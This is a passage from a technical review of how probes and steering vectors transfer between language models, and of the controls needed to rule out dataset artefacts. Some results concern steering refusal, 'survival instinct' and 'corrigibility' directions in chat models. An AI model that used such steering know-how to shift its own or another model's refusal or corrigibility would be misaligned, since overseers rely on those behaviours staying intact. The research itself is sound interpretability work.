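Two directions can have similar neighbours in their own models and still affect the models' output differently. To test for this, researchers fit a map between model A and model B using text unrelated to the concept, then use the map to convert A's direction into one for B. They compare how well this direction and B's own steer B's output and score new texts for the concept. Kim and Han's steering experiment in Mistral was a version of this test that used anchor prompts instead of a fitted map.

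### Why a probe and a steering vector need different maps

A steering vector is a change to an activation. Suppose that steering moves A's activation from $h$ to $h+\delta$. The map from A to B multiplies by a matrix $M_{A\to B}$ and adds an offset $b$, so the corresponding change in B is

$$\big(M_{A\to B}(h+\delta)+b\big)-\big(M_{A\to B}\,h+b\big)=M_{A\to B}\,\delta.$$

The forward map therefore carries a steering vector, and the offset cancels.

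A probe is a direction $w_A$ that turns an activation into a score, $w_A\cdot h_A$. To use it in B, we need a way to get that score from B's activation $h_B$. The reverse map estimates A's activation from B's, which gives

$$w_A\cdot h_A\;\approx\; w_A\cdot\big(M_{B\to A}\,h_B+b'\big)=\big(M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A\big)\cdot h_B+\text{constant}.$$

The probe in B is therefore $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to A's probe. The constant shifts every score equally, so it does not affect the AUROC.

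Suppose model B's activations hold the same two numbers as model A's, except that the second is ten times as large. A text with activation (3, 2) in A then has activation (3, 20) in B. The probe (1, 1) gives the text a score of 5 in A, and the matching probe in B, (1, 0.1), gives the same score. Steering by (1, 1) moves A's activation to (4, 3), which corresponds to (4, 30) in B, so the matching steering vector in B is (1, 10). The probe and steering vector are both (1, 1) in A, but their cosine similarity in B is only 0.20. Using (1, 10) as a probe in B would give the text a score of 203, almost all of it from the second number.

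The two rules give the same vector when the map between models is a rotation, because the reverse map is then the transpose of the forward map. They give different vectors when one model's space is stretched unevenly relative to the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used both rules to transfer vectors between models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer when each is mapped with its own rule.

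### Truth and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker used the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and the neutral-text maps described in earlier sections. They tested two concepts on each of the six ordered pairs of models, for twelve tests in total. In each test, they carried over the source model's mean difference for steering and its direction from the discriminant family for reading. They computed the reading direction at the setting of $\lambda/\tau$ that gave the best probe in the target model.

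For truthfulness, they measured how much steering increased the log-probability of a question's true answer relative to its most probable false one. Steering each of the three models with its own mean difference raised this margin by 0.33 to 0.60, which multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 1.4 to 1.8. For sentiment, they gave the model the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering changed the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

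Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so two vectors must be set to comparable strengths before their effects can be compared fairly. Sadeghi and Becker matched the vectors by their side effect on 200 neutral sentences. For each sentence, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. They set a small limit on the average divergence for each model and concept, and measured every vector's steering effect at that limit. This prevents a carried vector from succeeding merely because it disrupts the model more, at least on neutral text, though the disruption on the questions and reviews themselves could still differ.

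They summarised each test with two ratios:

$$\rho_{\text{probe}}=\frac{\text{AUROC of carried probe}-0.5}{\text{AUROC of B's own probe}-0.5},\qquad \rho_{\text{steer}}=\frac{\text{effect of carried mean difference}}{\text{effect of B's own mean difference}}.$$

| Source and target | Truth, probe | Truth, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
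| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Probes carried from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of the 12 tests. Sentiment steering transferred better than truth steering in all six pairs, although truth directions had seemed to transfer better between datasets (Section 4). The maps fit the truth texts less well than the reviews, which may explain part of the difference.

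Before running the tests, Sadeghi and Becker defined a ratio of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak sharing. By this rule, nine of the 12 tests were inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio fell between the thresholds. The models shared only the probe in one test (truth from Llama to Gemma) and both the probe and the steering vector in two (sentiment from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen). No test could have been classified as "neither shared", because that also required the map to fit the concept texts nearly as well as neutral text, which it never did. They therefore describe their result as a tendency.

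The tendency is also weaker than the count of 11 suggests, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to classes about 2.66 standard deviations apart. A carried probe that kept 70% of that separation would still have an AUROC of 0.91, which is 86% of the original above-chance performance. When Sadeghi and Becker recalculated the ratios from the separation itself, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of it. These ratios exceeded the steering ratio in all six truth tests but in only three of the six sentiment tests.

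The two ratios also use different source directions, since the best probe is not the mean difference. When the researchers used one intermediate setting of the family for both ratios, the steering ratio was about 1 in three of the truth tests but 0.4 to 0.5 in the other three. The twelve tests are also not independent. Gemma is in eight of them, so anything unusual about Gemma affects most of the table.

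### What the controls add

Transfer largely fails with the wrong map. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the forward map, the probes kept −10% to 17% of the above-chance performance, compared with 86% to 91% with the right map. When they carried Gemma's mean differences into the other models with the transposed reverse map, the vectors had almost no steering effect (−0.13 to 0.07, compared with 0.62 to 0.81 with the right map).

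The formulas for the maps suggest why Gemma is so sensitive to this. Let $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ be the covariances of the two models' activations on the fitting text, and let $C$ be the covariance between B's activations and A's. For a least-squares fit without a penalty,

$$M_{A\to B}=C\,\Sigma_A^{-1},\qquad M_{B\to A}^{\top}=\Sigma_B^{-1}\,C.$$

The forward map corrects for uneven variance in the source model, and the transposed reverse map corrects for it in the target model. Gemma's mean difference lies mostly along directions that do not carry the concept, probably ones with very large variance (Section 2). When this difference is mapped from Gemma to another model, the forward map shrinks its components along those directions, whereas the transposed reverse map enlarges them. Mapping a probe into Gemma requires a correction for Gemma's variance, which only the transposed reverse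 map provides.

A rotation is a stricter control because it cannot stretch anything. Probes carried by a rotation fitted on the same neutral text kept 80% to 95% of the target's above-chance performance in 10 of the 12 tests. In the other two, which carried sentiment into Gemma, they kept only 57% and 76%. Much of the transfer in reading therefore doesn't depend on the map's flexibility, which is good evidence that the models arrange these concepts in similar ways. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotated vectors, so their data don't show whether a rotation is enough for steering.

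Another control replaces the carried vector with a random one that has the same side effect on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker ran it for a third concept, "unknown", using trivia questions that the models could decline to answer. The "unknown" direction points from questions a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts to questions it never answered correctly. Steering along it should make the model say "I don't know" more often. The researchers measured this on questions where the model's first answer was wrong and its later answers varied.

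For this concept, $\rho_{\text{probe}}$ subtracts chance performance, but $\rho_{\text{steer}}$ does not subtract the effect of a random push. The last column of the table subtracts that effect.

| Source and target | Rise with carried vector (points) | Rise with target's own | Rise with random vector | Share kept | Share kept above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 12.0 | 30.1 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
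| Llama to Gemma | 10.4 | 18.3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen to Llama | 13.2 | 44.4 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 7.3 | 18.3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Gemma to Llama | 14.4 | 44.4 | 7 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 23.9 | 30.1 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

In three of the six pairs, the carried vector did only slightly better than a random one. The corrected shares are rough because they depend on one random direction per model, but they show why the control matters, since almost any disturbance can make an uncertain model abstain. This is less of a problem for truth and sentiment, because a random vector should be about as likely to lower those scores as to raise them.

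### When the map builds the target's direction

All these tests depend on fitting the map without the contrast prompts. Section 6 showed that with fewer prompts than dimensions, an unrestricted map fitted on the contrast prompts reproduces the target's direction exactly, whatever the labels. Adding more prompts does not solve the problem. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per prompt, and let $y$ be a list containing $1/|P|$ for each positive prompt and $-1/|N|$ for each negative one. The mean differences are then $d_A=X_A^{\top}y$ and $d_B=X_B^{\top}y$. For a least-squares map $M$ fitted on these prompts,

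$$d_B-M d_A=X_B^{\top}\,(y-\hat y),$$

where $\hat y$ is the best linear prediction of $y$ from A's activations. If A's activations predict the labels perfectly, the right-hand side is zero and the carried direction is identical to B's own. The two models could represent the concept in unrelated ways, and the transfer would still succeed as long as A can tell the two sets of prompts apart. Steering B with the result would then only repeat the experiment with B's own vector.

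This affects the main results of Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They transferred steering vectors for eleven concepts between chat versions of Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, using least-squares maps fitted on each concept's own contrast prompts. For the seven concepts that came from sets of two-choice questions, they measured the probability of the choice that matches the concept. The results with Llama 2 as the target include the following.

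| Concept | No steering | Llama 2's own vector | Vector from Qwen2 | Vector from Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 33.86% | 60.00% | 59.95% | 59.97% |
| Corrigibility | 63.80% | 91.20% | 91.36% | 91.41% |

Huang and colleagues take the agreement, to within about a fifth of a percentage point, as evidence that a simple linear transformation aligns the models' representations, but we would also expect it if the maps had largely rebuilt Llama 2's own vectors. Their results for emotions varied more. On a 10-point scale for happiness, for example, Llama 2 scored 8.52 with its own vector and 9.16 with the one from Qwen2. They chose the steering strengths for emotions by hand, so differences in strength could account for some of the variation.

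Huang and colleagues also fitted maps on the prompts for one concept and used them to transfer the vector for another. They report that these maps worked too, which is much better evidence because the map could not simply copy the target model's own vector for the transferred concept. This test is still less demanding than one using a map fitted on neutral text if the prompts for the two concepts share a format. For instance, a map fitted on two-choice questions about sycophancy could learn how both models represent the choice of an answer, which might be enough to transfer part of the vector for survival instinct.

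### Transfers within a model family

Chen and colleagues avoided the map-fitting problem by using general internet text. They studied one pair of models from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families, and trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty when the two failed to undo each other. For the Pythia pair, they tested probes on eight classification datasets. They trained a probe on the 70-million-parameter model, then applied it to activations mapped from the 160-million-parameter model into the smaller model's space. This probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

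One study tested whether steering vectors that make a model reply in another European language transfer between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The transferred vectors worked on average, but the results for individual languages fell into two groups, one with nearly the full effect of the target model's own vector and one with almost none. Transfer worked better for more common languages. It was weaker for vectors meant to make the model follow formatting instructions. An average over concepts can therefore hide near-total failures, and successful transfer of one concept is poor evidence that another will transfer.

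Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering vectors on different models, so their results can't show which transfers better. They also chose the larger model's layer by its correlation with the smaller model's, which tends to favour transfer. Even so, the match was incomplete. When they fed mapped activations from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma into the larger model and ran its remaining layers, its prediction loss was 39% higher than usual.

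Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such transfers in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They suppose that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer learn a common set of features, and that each model's activation space is a linear projection of the space those features span. If two such models use the same features to the same degree for each text, a linear map plus an offset will relate their activations. The researchers report that maps from a smaller to a larger model preserved the effect of steering vectors, including one that made Gemma write more about dogs.

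The hypothesis is limited to models that share a tokenizer and training data. The three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested come from different companies and use different tokenizers, so their transfers show that some of the correspondence extends beyond the hypothesis's scope. The correspondence may be less exact for such models, which would be consistent with steering losing some of its effect after transfer. The maps' poor fit on concept texts could also cause this loss, and the data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

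### Many vectors can produce the same behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors can have the same effect, so a vector carried over from another model could steer B exactly as well as B's own without representing the same thing.

Their proposition concerns small pushes. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's logits, the scores it converts into next-token probabilities, respond to a small change in the activation. Adding a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the logits by about $\alpha Jv$. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $Jv_0=0$, then

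$$J(v+\beta v_0)=Jv\quad\text{for every number }\beta.$$

When the rank of $J$ is less than the number of dimensions, such a $v_0$ exists, and infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$. For example, if only the first of two coordinates affects the output, steering with (1, 5) has the same effect as steering with (1, −5), although the cosine similarity between them is −0.92.

The algebra is correct, but the proof treats $J$ as a single matrix when each prompt has its own. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, so exact equivalence requires a $v_0$ that has no effect on any prompt. In practice, a vector with a very small effect on every prompt would be enough, but whether models have many such vectors is an empirical question.

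Venkatesh and Kurapath computed difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in a Llama model and a small Qwen model, using 50 pairs of prompts for each trait. They steered each model with the original vector and with the same vector plus a random perpendicular one, then had classifiers score the replies to 100 new prompts. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average difference between the two sets of scores was 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, below the 0.2 threshold under which they treat a difference as negligible.

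The trait scores do seem insensitive to an added random component, but the model's outputs changed a great deal. In a separate test, the researchers added a perpendicular vector of the same length as the original and measured the change in the logits. This change was 85% to 105% as large as the change the original vector caused in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as large in Llama. These vectors are therefore far from equivalent under the proposition, which requires identical outputs.

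Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same data differently. They compare the effect of adding the perpendicular vector to the effect of replacing the original vector with a random one, and find ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing a vector removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, the ratio is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, even in a model where every direction affects the output. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower because the original vector had a larger effect than a random one.

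Their estimate of how many directions are inactive has a similar weakness. They counted the directions along which activations varied over 200 prompts and found about 60 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. Activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have appeared inactive regardless of how the model works. Shifting activations along a direction can also have a strong effect even if they rarely vary along it on their own. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions without variation are the ones without effect.

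They also compared the mean difference with a principal component from the same prompts. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 are unlikely to both make text more positive. More probably, at least one had little effect at that strength, in which case the similar scores are weak evidence that the vectors are equivalent. In a test with several kinds of prompt, the difference in scores for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on the familiar kind, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

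With two models, five traits and these problems, the experiment does not establish how large the set of equivalent vectors is. Simple geometry gives good support for the more limited conclusion that similar steering does not imply similar vectors. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to a steering vector produces a new vector whose cosine with the original is 0.71. If the addition does not affect the measured trait, both vectors get the same trait score.

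Sadeghi and Becker found a clearer case between models. The sentiment vectors they transferred to Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference vector, no higher than when the source model's labels were shuffled. Yet the transferred vectors had 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own vector. The cosines were positive, reaching 0.64, away from the mean-difference end of the discriminant family, where correcting for uneven variance removes much of the irrelevant material. The low cosines at the mean-difference end therefore seem to come from parts of Gemma's vector that have little to do with sentiment. A researcher who looked only at the cosine there would have concluded, probably wrongly, that Gemma represents sentiment differently.

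### What a successful transfer establishes

The neutral text has no concept labels, so the map cannot directly copy the target's direction. If a vector carried from A to B then steers much better than a random one with the same side effect, A's contrast has identified something in B that affects its behaviour in the expected way. This conclusion doesn't require the vector to be unique. The evidence is good for sentiment, fairly good for truth, and mixed for "unknown", where half of the transfers barely beat the random vector.

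A failed transfer is harder to interpret. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained at most 47% of the variance in B's activations on the concept texts, so a carried vector could lose half its effect because of the map alone. Fitting a second map on unlabelled text that resembles the contrast prompts, but excludes them, would help show how much of the loss the map causes.

Researchers can also make the test much stricter by comparing the whole next-token distribution under the carried and native vectors, on many kinds of prompt, instead of comparing one trait score. A trait score is a single number per reply, and many different vectors can produce the same average. In Venkatesh and Kurapath's data, the full set of logits separated vectors that the trait scores did not.

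It also helps to include a task whose results would differ under the competing explanations. For refusal, the task could be asking the model whether a request would cause harm, which distinguished the harm direction from the refusal direction within one model (Section 1). If a vector carried from Llama makes Qwen decline requests but also makes it classify harmless requests as harmful, the vector behaves like a harm direction in Qwen, even if it was labelled a refusal direction in Llama.

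Even a vector that passes all these tests can contain a confound, because the map transfers every component of the mean difference that has a counterpart in the second model. If the harmful prompts are mostly about weapons, the transferred vector will include a weapons component, which may itself make the second model more cautious. The vector would then have the same effect in both models because both respond to the topic in the same way.

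## Separating a shared concept from a shared dataset artefact

Researchers can use several controls for confounds that a transfer test cannot detect. In order of compute, these range from a control that uses no language model to one that requires training the same model more than once.

### Word counts as a baseline

Texts that differ in a concept usually differ in vocabulary as well. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how much, using 200 English stories for each side of their 1,036 contrasts. They represented each story by its counts of single words and word pairs, giving rarer terms more weight. They then applied the usual difference-of-means method to these weighted counts instead of activations, subtracting one side's average from the other's and scoring held-out stories along the resulting direction.

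Word counts separated the stories with a median AUROC of 0.986, and 92% of the contrasts scored above 0.90. Removing 107 common function words lowered the median only to 0.984. In the contrast between admitting and hiding an error, for example, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting one and in none of the stories about hiding one. A language model that separates these stories almost perfectly therefore does little better than word counts.

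However, a high baseline does not show that the model's direction represents only vocabulary, because a writer who describes an apology will probably use the word "sorry". To test how much the directions depend on particular words, the researchers found the 30 words most typical of each side in ten contrasts. They replaced all 60 words in each contrast with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", then recomputed the vectors in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. The other two were "universalism" at 0.91 and "utilitarian push" at 0.78, so the second vector lost about 39% of its squared length. Replacing 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or higher.

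Masking rules out a vector that depends only on a few dozen giveaway words, but not one that depends on vocabulary more broadly. Stories without "sorry" and "admit" may still contain many other clues, such as "regret" and "fault", and Scherbakov and colleagues did not report how well word counts separate the masked stories. If the AUROC is still 0.95 after masking, the new vector could represent the remaining clues. They also found that in a middle layer of Qwen, a token's score along a concept direction had a correlation of 0.44 with how typical the preceding words were of one side of the contrast or the other. The direction could summarise the vocabulary read so far, although a direction for the concept itself would also correlate with those words.

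A contrast is more informative when word counts separate its two sets of stories poorly. For "self-preservation", word counts alone, excluding function words, gave an AUROC of 0.62, and the vector computed after masking had a cosine of 0.96 with the original. If a model's direction separates those stories with an AUROC well above 0.62, it must use something besides word counts.

Vocabulary can also make models agree with each other. Some contrasts in the story data give more stable vectors than others, and the stability rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 between models. At least part of this agreement comes from the stories, because the similarity between word frequencies on the two sides of a contrast, which is measured without any model, predicted stability with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65.

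The same idea applies to the comparison of concept geometry in Section 6, where each concept's cosines with the others had a median correlation of 0.987 between models. The word-count vectors have cosines with each other too, so they give a third table, which we can call $T$. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the tables of models A and B, and $r_{AT}$ and $r_{BT}$ are their correlations with the word table, the agreement that remains after allowing for words is the partial correlation

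$$r_{AB\cdot T}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AT}\,r_{BT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AT}^2)(1-r_{BT}^2)}}.$$

Scherbakov and colleagues did not include a word table in their comparison, so the values in the first column below are hypothetical.

| Correlation of each model's table with the word table | Agreement between models after allowing for words |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 |

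Words could explain most of the agreement between the models only if the word table matched the models' tables almost perfectly. A lower correlation would show that the models share something word counts don't capture. That might not be the concepts, since word counts also leave out sentence form and treat "car" and "vehicle" as unrelated. Correcting for word counts can also remove too much, since warmth and compassion share vocabulary partly because they are related concepts.

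### Why a random vector is too easy to beat

Many studies compare a concept direction with a random one. To see how weak this test is, take any fixed direction in a space with $d$ dimensions. Its squared cosines with a set of $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random vector is equally likely to lie along any of them, so its expected squared cosine with the fixed direction is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2\big]=\frac{1}{d}.$$

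For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the expected squared cosine is about 0.00024, so a typical cosine is about 0.016 in magnitude. Almost any direction related to the texts will exceed this.

Henry ran this comparison on 17 concepts in 29 base models. Removing the concept direction from the activations reduced the separation between the two sets of texts by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. The ratio is over 900, but Henry did not treat it as an effect size because it grows with the width of the model. Removing a direction for sentence length would presumably also have reduced the separation more than removing a random one, if sentence length differed between the sets.

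In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used random controls in the largest transfer experiment so far. They fitted linear maps between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and used them to transfer directions for refusal, correct answers and sentiment. They scored each refusal direction by how often adding it made the target model decline harmless requests, relative to the target's own refusal direction. With maps fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the native direction's effect, compared with 1% for a random direction and 0% for a random source direction transferred through the same map.

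These controls are necessary because steering a model along a random direction sometimes changes its behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Syed in which random directions had about as much effect as a misalignment direction transferred between model families. Even if a transferred direction has more effect than a random one, it may still represent harm or topic rather than refusal.

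When Armstrong and colleagues added 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, without labels, to the text used to fit the maps, the carried refusal direction's effect rose from 54% to 102%. They explain this by coverage, meaning how much of the source direction lies where the map had data. If $X$ holds the source model's centred activations on the fitting text and $\lambda$ is the penalty used in fitting, the coverage of a direction $\delta$, written as a row vector, is

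$$c=\frac{\lVert \delta\,S_\lambda\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\qquad S_\lambda=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}X.$$

The matrix $S_\lambda$ leaves components of $\delta$ almost unchanged in directions where the fitting text varies a lot, and shrinks them towards zero in directions where the text hardly varies. Recovery followed the coverage score across more than 16,000 runs. Coverage helps us interpret failures, because we can learn little about the target model from a direction that transfers badly when coverage is low.

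High coverage creates the opposite problem when the map is fitted on the concept's own kind of prompt. A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts can rebuild the target model's own direction as long as the source model can tell the two kinds apart (Section 7). Armstrong and colleagues take the transfer of refusal as evidence that the two models have corresponding mechanisms. The 54% from a map fitted on ordinary questions is better evidence for this than the 102% from a map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts.

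### Nulls that use the same texts

A more demanding null keeps the texts and removes only the concept, most simply by shuffling the labels. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) applied this to directions that predict which of two replies people prefer. Flipping each label with probability one half gave directions that had cosines of 0.004 and −0.011 with the real ones in two datasets and predicted new preferences no better than chance. In one of the datasets, the fitted weights for the flipped labels were almost as large as the real ones (1.124 against 1.136), so the size of the weights was not evidence that they had captured anything.

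For a comparison between models, it matters how the researcher shuffles. If the labels are shuffled separately in each model, the two directions will be unrelated and the null will be nearly as easy to beat as a random vector. The same shuffled labels should go into both models. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two models' centred activations for text $i$, $M$ a rotation fitted on other texts, and $s_i$ a random label of +1 or −1. Up to a constant, the shuffled directions are $d_A=\sum_i s_i a_i$ and $d_B=\sum_i s_i b_i$, and

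$$(M d_A)\cdot d_B=\sum_i (M a_i)\cdot b_i+\sum_{i\neq j}s_i s_j\,(M a_i)\cdot b_j.$$

The last sum averages to zero, so the expected cosine is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i (M a_i)\cdot b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lVert a_i\rVert^2\;\sum_i\lVert b_i\rVert^2}}.$$

This measures how accurately the map places individual texts. If it is 0.7, directions computed from meaningless labels will have a cosine of about 0.7 between the models. A cosine of 0.75 for "the refusal direction" would then be hardly any evidence about refusal.

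A null cosine well above zero is realistic. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 language models. They reduced the models' activations to a common number of dimensions, equalised the variance along them and fitted a rotation on separate texts. After this alignment, the difference between two concepts, such as dog and cat, had an average cosine of 0.91 between models, but even the difference between two image captions had a cosine of about 0.73. The concepts and captions came from different datasets, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough guide to what concepts add. Still, 0.73 is a much better reference point than zero for a mean difference after this kind of alignment.

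Researchers can also split the same prompts by an unrelated property, such as whether they mention a number, and compute that direction in both models. If refusal and mentioning a number both give 0.9, the models evidently represent these texts similarly, but the 0.9 is not specific to refusal. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) uses a related null within image models. It tests whether a concept direction from one part of a dataset fits another part better than it fits random pairs drawn from all the data. The "fragmentation score" is the share of these comparisons that fail, from 0 for a consistent direction to 1 for one that never carries over.

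Comparing untrained networks shows how much agreement comes from the architecture and the raw text. Shang and colleagues found almost no agreement between randomly initialised networks about the direction from one input to another. But these networks still scored 0.87 to 0.96 on another measure, which tests whether the offset between two models is the same for two different inputs. Anyone who reported only that second measure could have mistaken a difference between the models' means for shared knowledge.

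*Convergence Without Understanding* found untrained networks more alike than trained ones (Section 1), which seems to contradict the near-zero result. The difference may come from the preparation, since equalising the variance reduces the influence of a few dominant axes. The untrained networks must therefore go through the same procedure as the trained ones. They are also a weak control for topic. An untrained network can detect repeated words but has not learned that "ransomware" and "phishing" are related, so two trained models could share a topic confound that is absent from the untrained networks.

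If researchers choose the layers that agree best, they have to repeat that choice when computing the null distribution. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds this step to the shuffling test from Section 6. It reorders the second model's texts in the same way at every layer, recomputes the similarity for every pair of layers, and takes the maximum again.

### Crossing concepts with datasets

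The controls so far use one dataset, so they can only test for artefacts someone has thought of. A stronger design is to compute the direction from dataset 1 in model A and from dataset 2 in model B. If the datasets have different confounds, only the concept should make the two directions agree.

Psychologists have used this logic since 1959, when Campbell and Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They worried that two questionnaires might correlate because both are questionnaires, even if they measure different traits. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) calls such correlations method effects and recommends the matrix for measures of bias in language models. To apply the matrix to concept directions, a researcher treats each dataset as a method. The researcher then measures every concept by every method and correlates all the results, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*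 (2026) explains.

The following values are invented. Each is a cosine between a direction from model A, mapped into model B, and a direction computed in model B.

| | Same dataset in both models | Different datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Different concepts | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The agreement of 0.9 in the top left comes mostly from the dataset. Replacing the dataset lowers it to 0.3, whereas replacing the concept lowers it only to 0.6. Because 0.3 is less than 0.6, the results fail Campbell and Fiske's requirement, listed in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), that the same concept measured by different methods agree more than different concepts measured by the same method. Most published comparisons report only the top left value, which looks like strong evidence for a shared concept when the other two are missing.

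We can estimate the shares by treating each direction as a sum of perpendicular parts, as in Section 2. Suppose a fraction $c$ of its squared length comes from the concept, a fraction $s$ comes from the dataset, and the rest is specific to the model. The four cosines are then $c+s$, $c$, $s$ and 0. In the table, $c$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.6, so the direction has a cosine of only $\sqrt{0.3}=0.55$ with the concept direction.

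If the bottom right value were 0.2 instead of 0, all the directions would have something in common, perhaps because the positive texts are longer in every dataset. Subtracting this shared 0.2 leaves 0.1 for the concept and 0.4 for the dataset. Together with the shared part, these add up to 0.7, so the remaining 0.2 of the top left value must come from something specific to this concept in this dataset.

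That last kind of artefact is easy to overlook. Suppose that in dataset 1, harmful requests are mostly commands and harmless ones are mostly questions, but positive and negative reviews do not differ in form. The refusal and sentiment directions from dataset 1 might then have little in common, which would seem to suggest that the dataset has no confound. The confound would show up only as a mismatch between the refusal directions from datasets 1 and 2. The top right value is therefore the most important one, but its usefulness depends on how much the datasets differ, since two collections of harmful requests about crime will share a topic confound.

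None of the studies described so far ran the full design on two models, but some ran parts of it. Joad and colleagues used one model to compute the harmful-refusal contrast (HR − BA) and the benign-refusal contrast (BR − BA) described in Section 3. They computed each contrast twice, once from their main pool of prompts and once from a separate set of labelled replies.

| Direction from the separate set | Cosine with harmful-refusal direction from main pool | Cosine with benign-refusal direction from main pool |
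|---|---|---|
| Harmful refusals | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Benign refusals | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The harmful-refusal contrast passes the test, because 0.70 is higher than the other values in its row and column. The benign-refusal contrast fails, because the two versions of that direction are less similar to each other than either is to a harmful-refusal direction. The direction from the separate set's 23 benign refusals is noisy, but its similarity to the harmful-refusal direction was still 0.53. Comparing "the benign-refusal direction" between two models would therefore not be very informative unless the comparison used several datasets.

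*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared directions for hallucination (false output presented as fact) in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Directions from the same dataset were largely alike, while those from different datasets were nearly perpendicular. The paper considers whether the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination or whether formatting and other artefacts dominate the directions. Comparisons within one dataset cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the kind of hallucination and the formatting both stay the same. If each dataset contained the same two kinds of hallucination, researchers could vary the kind and the formatting separately.

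The result can also depend on the measure. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the preference directions from two datasets had a cosine of 0.033, but their scores correlated at 0.610. This can happen when activations vary much more along some axes than others (Section 6). The table is therefore worth filling in twice, once with cosines and once with score correlations.

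Comparing directions from different datasets within each model as well shows how much changing the model matters. If refusal directions from two datasets have a cosine of 0.32 within model A and 0.30 between models A and B, changing the model lowers the cosine by only 0.02, and the datasets account for nearly all of the disagreement.

### How closely two training runs agree

Similarity scores also need an upper reference point, and a natural one is the agreement between two models that have the same architecture, training data and safety training but different random seeds in pretraining. Chang and colleagues measured this for refusal directions in the twelve models from Section 5, which came from three pretraining runs on the same data. For the results below, they took activations from the same layer and template token in every model.

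| Measure | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw cosine between refusal directions | 0.947 | −0.021 |
| Correlation between refusal scores | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.42 to 0.67 |

The raw cosine between runs is near zero because each run has its own arbitrary coordinates (Section 1). Models from the same run share their coordinates, and safety training with a new seed barely changes the direction. The refusal scores do not depend on the coordinates, so they give a fairer comparison between runs, but they also differ considerably. Noise in the directions cannot explain this difference, because directions computed from separate halves of the instructions gave scores that correlated above 0.99 after adjustment for sample size.

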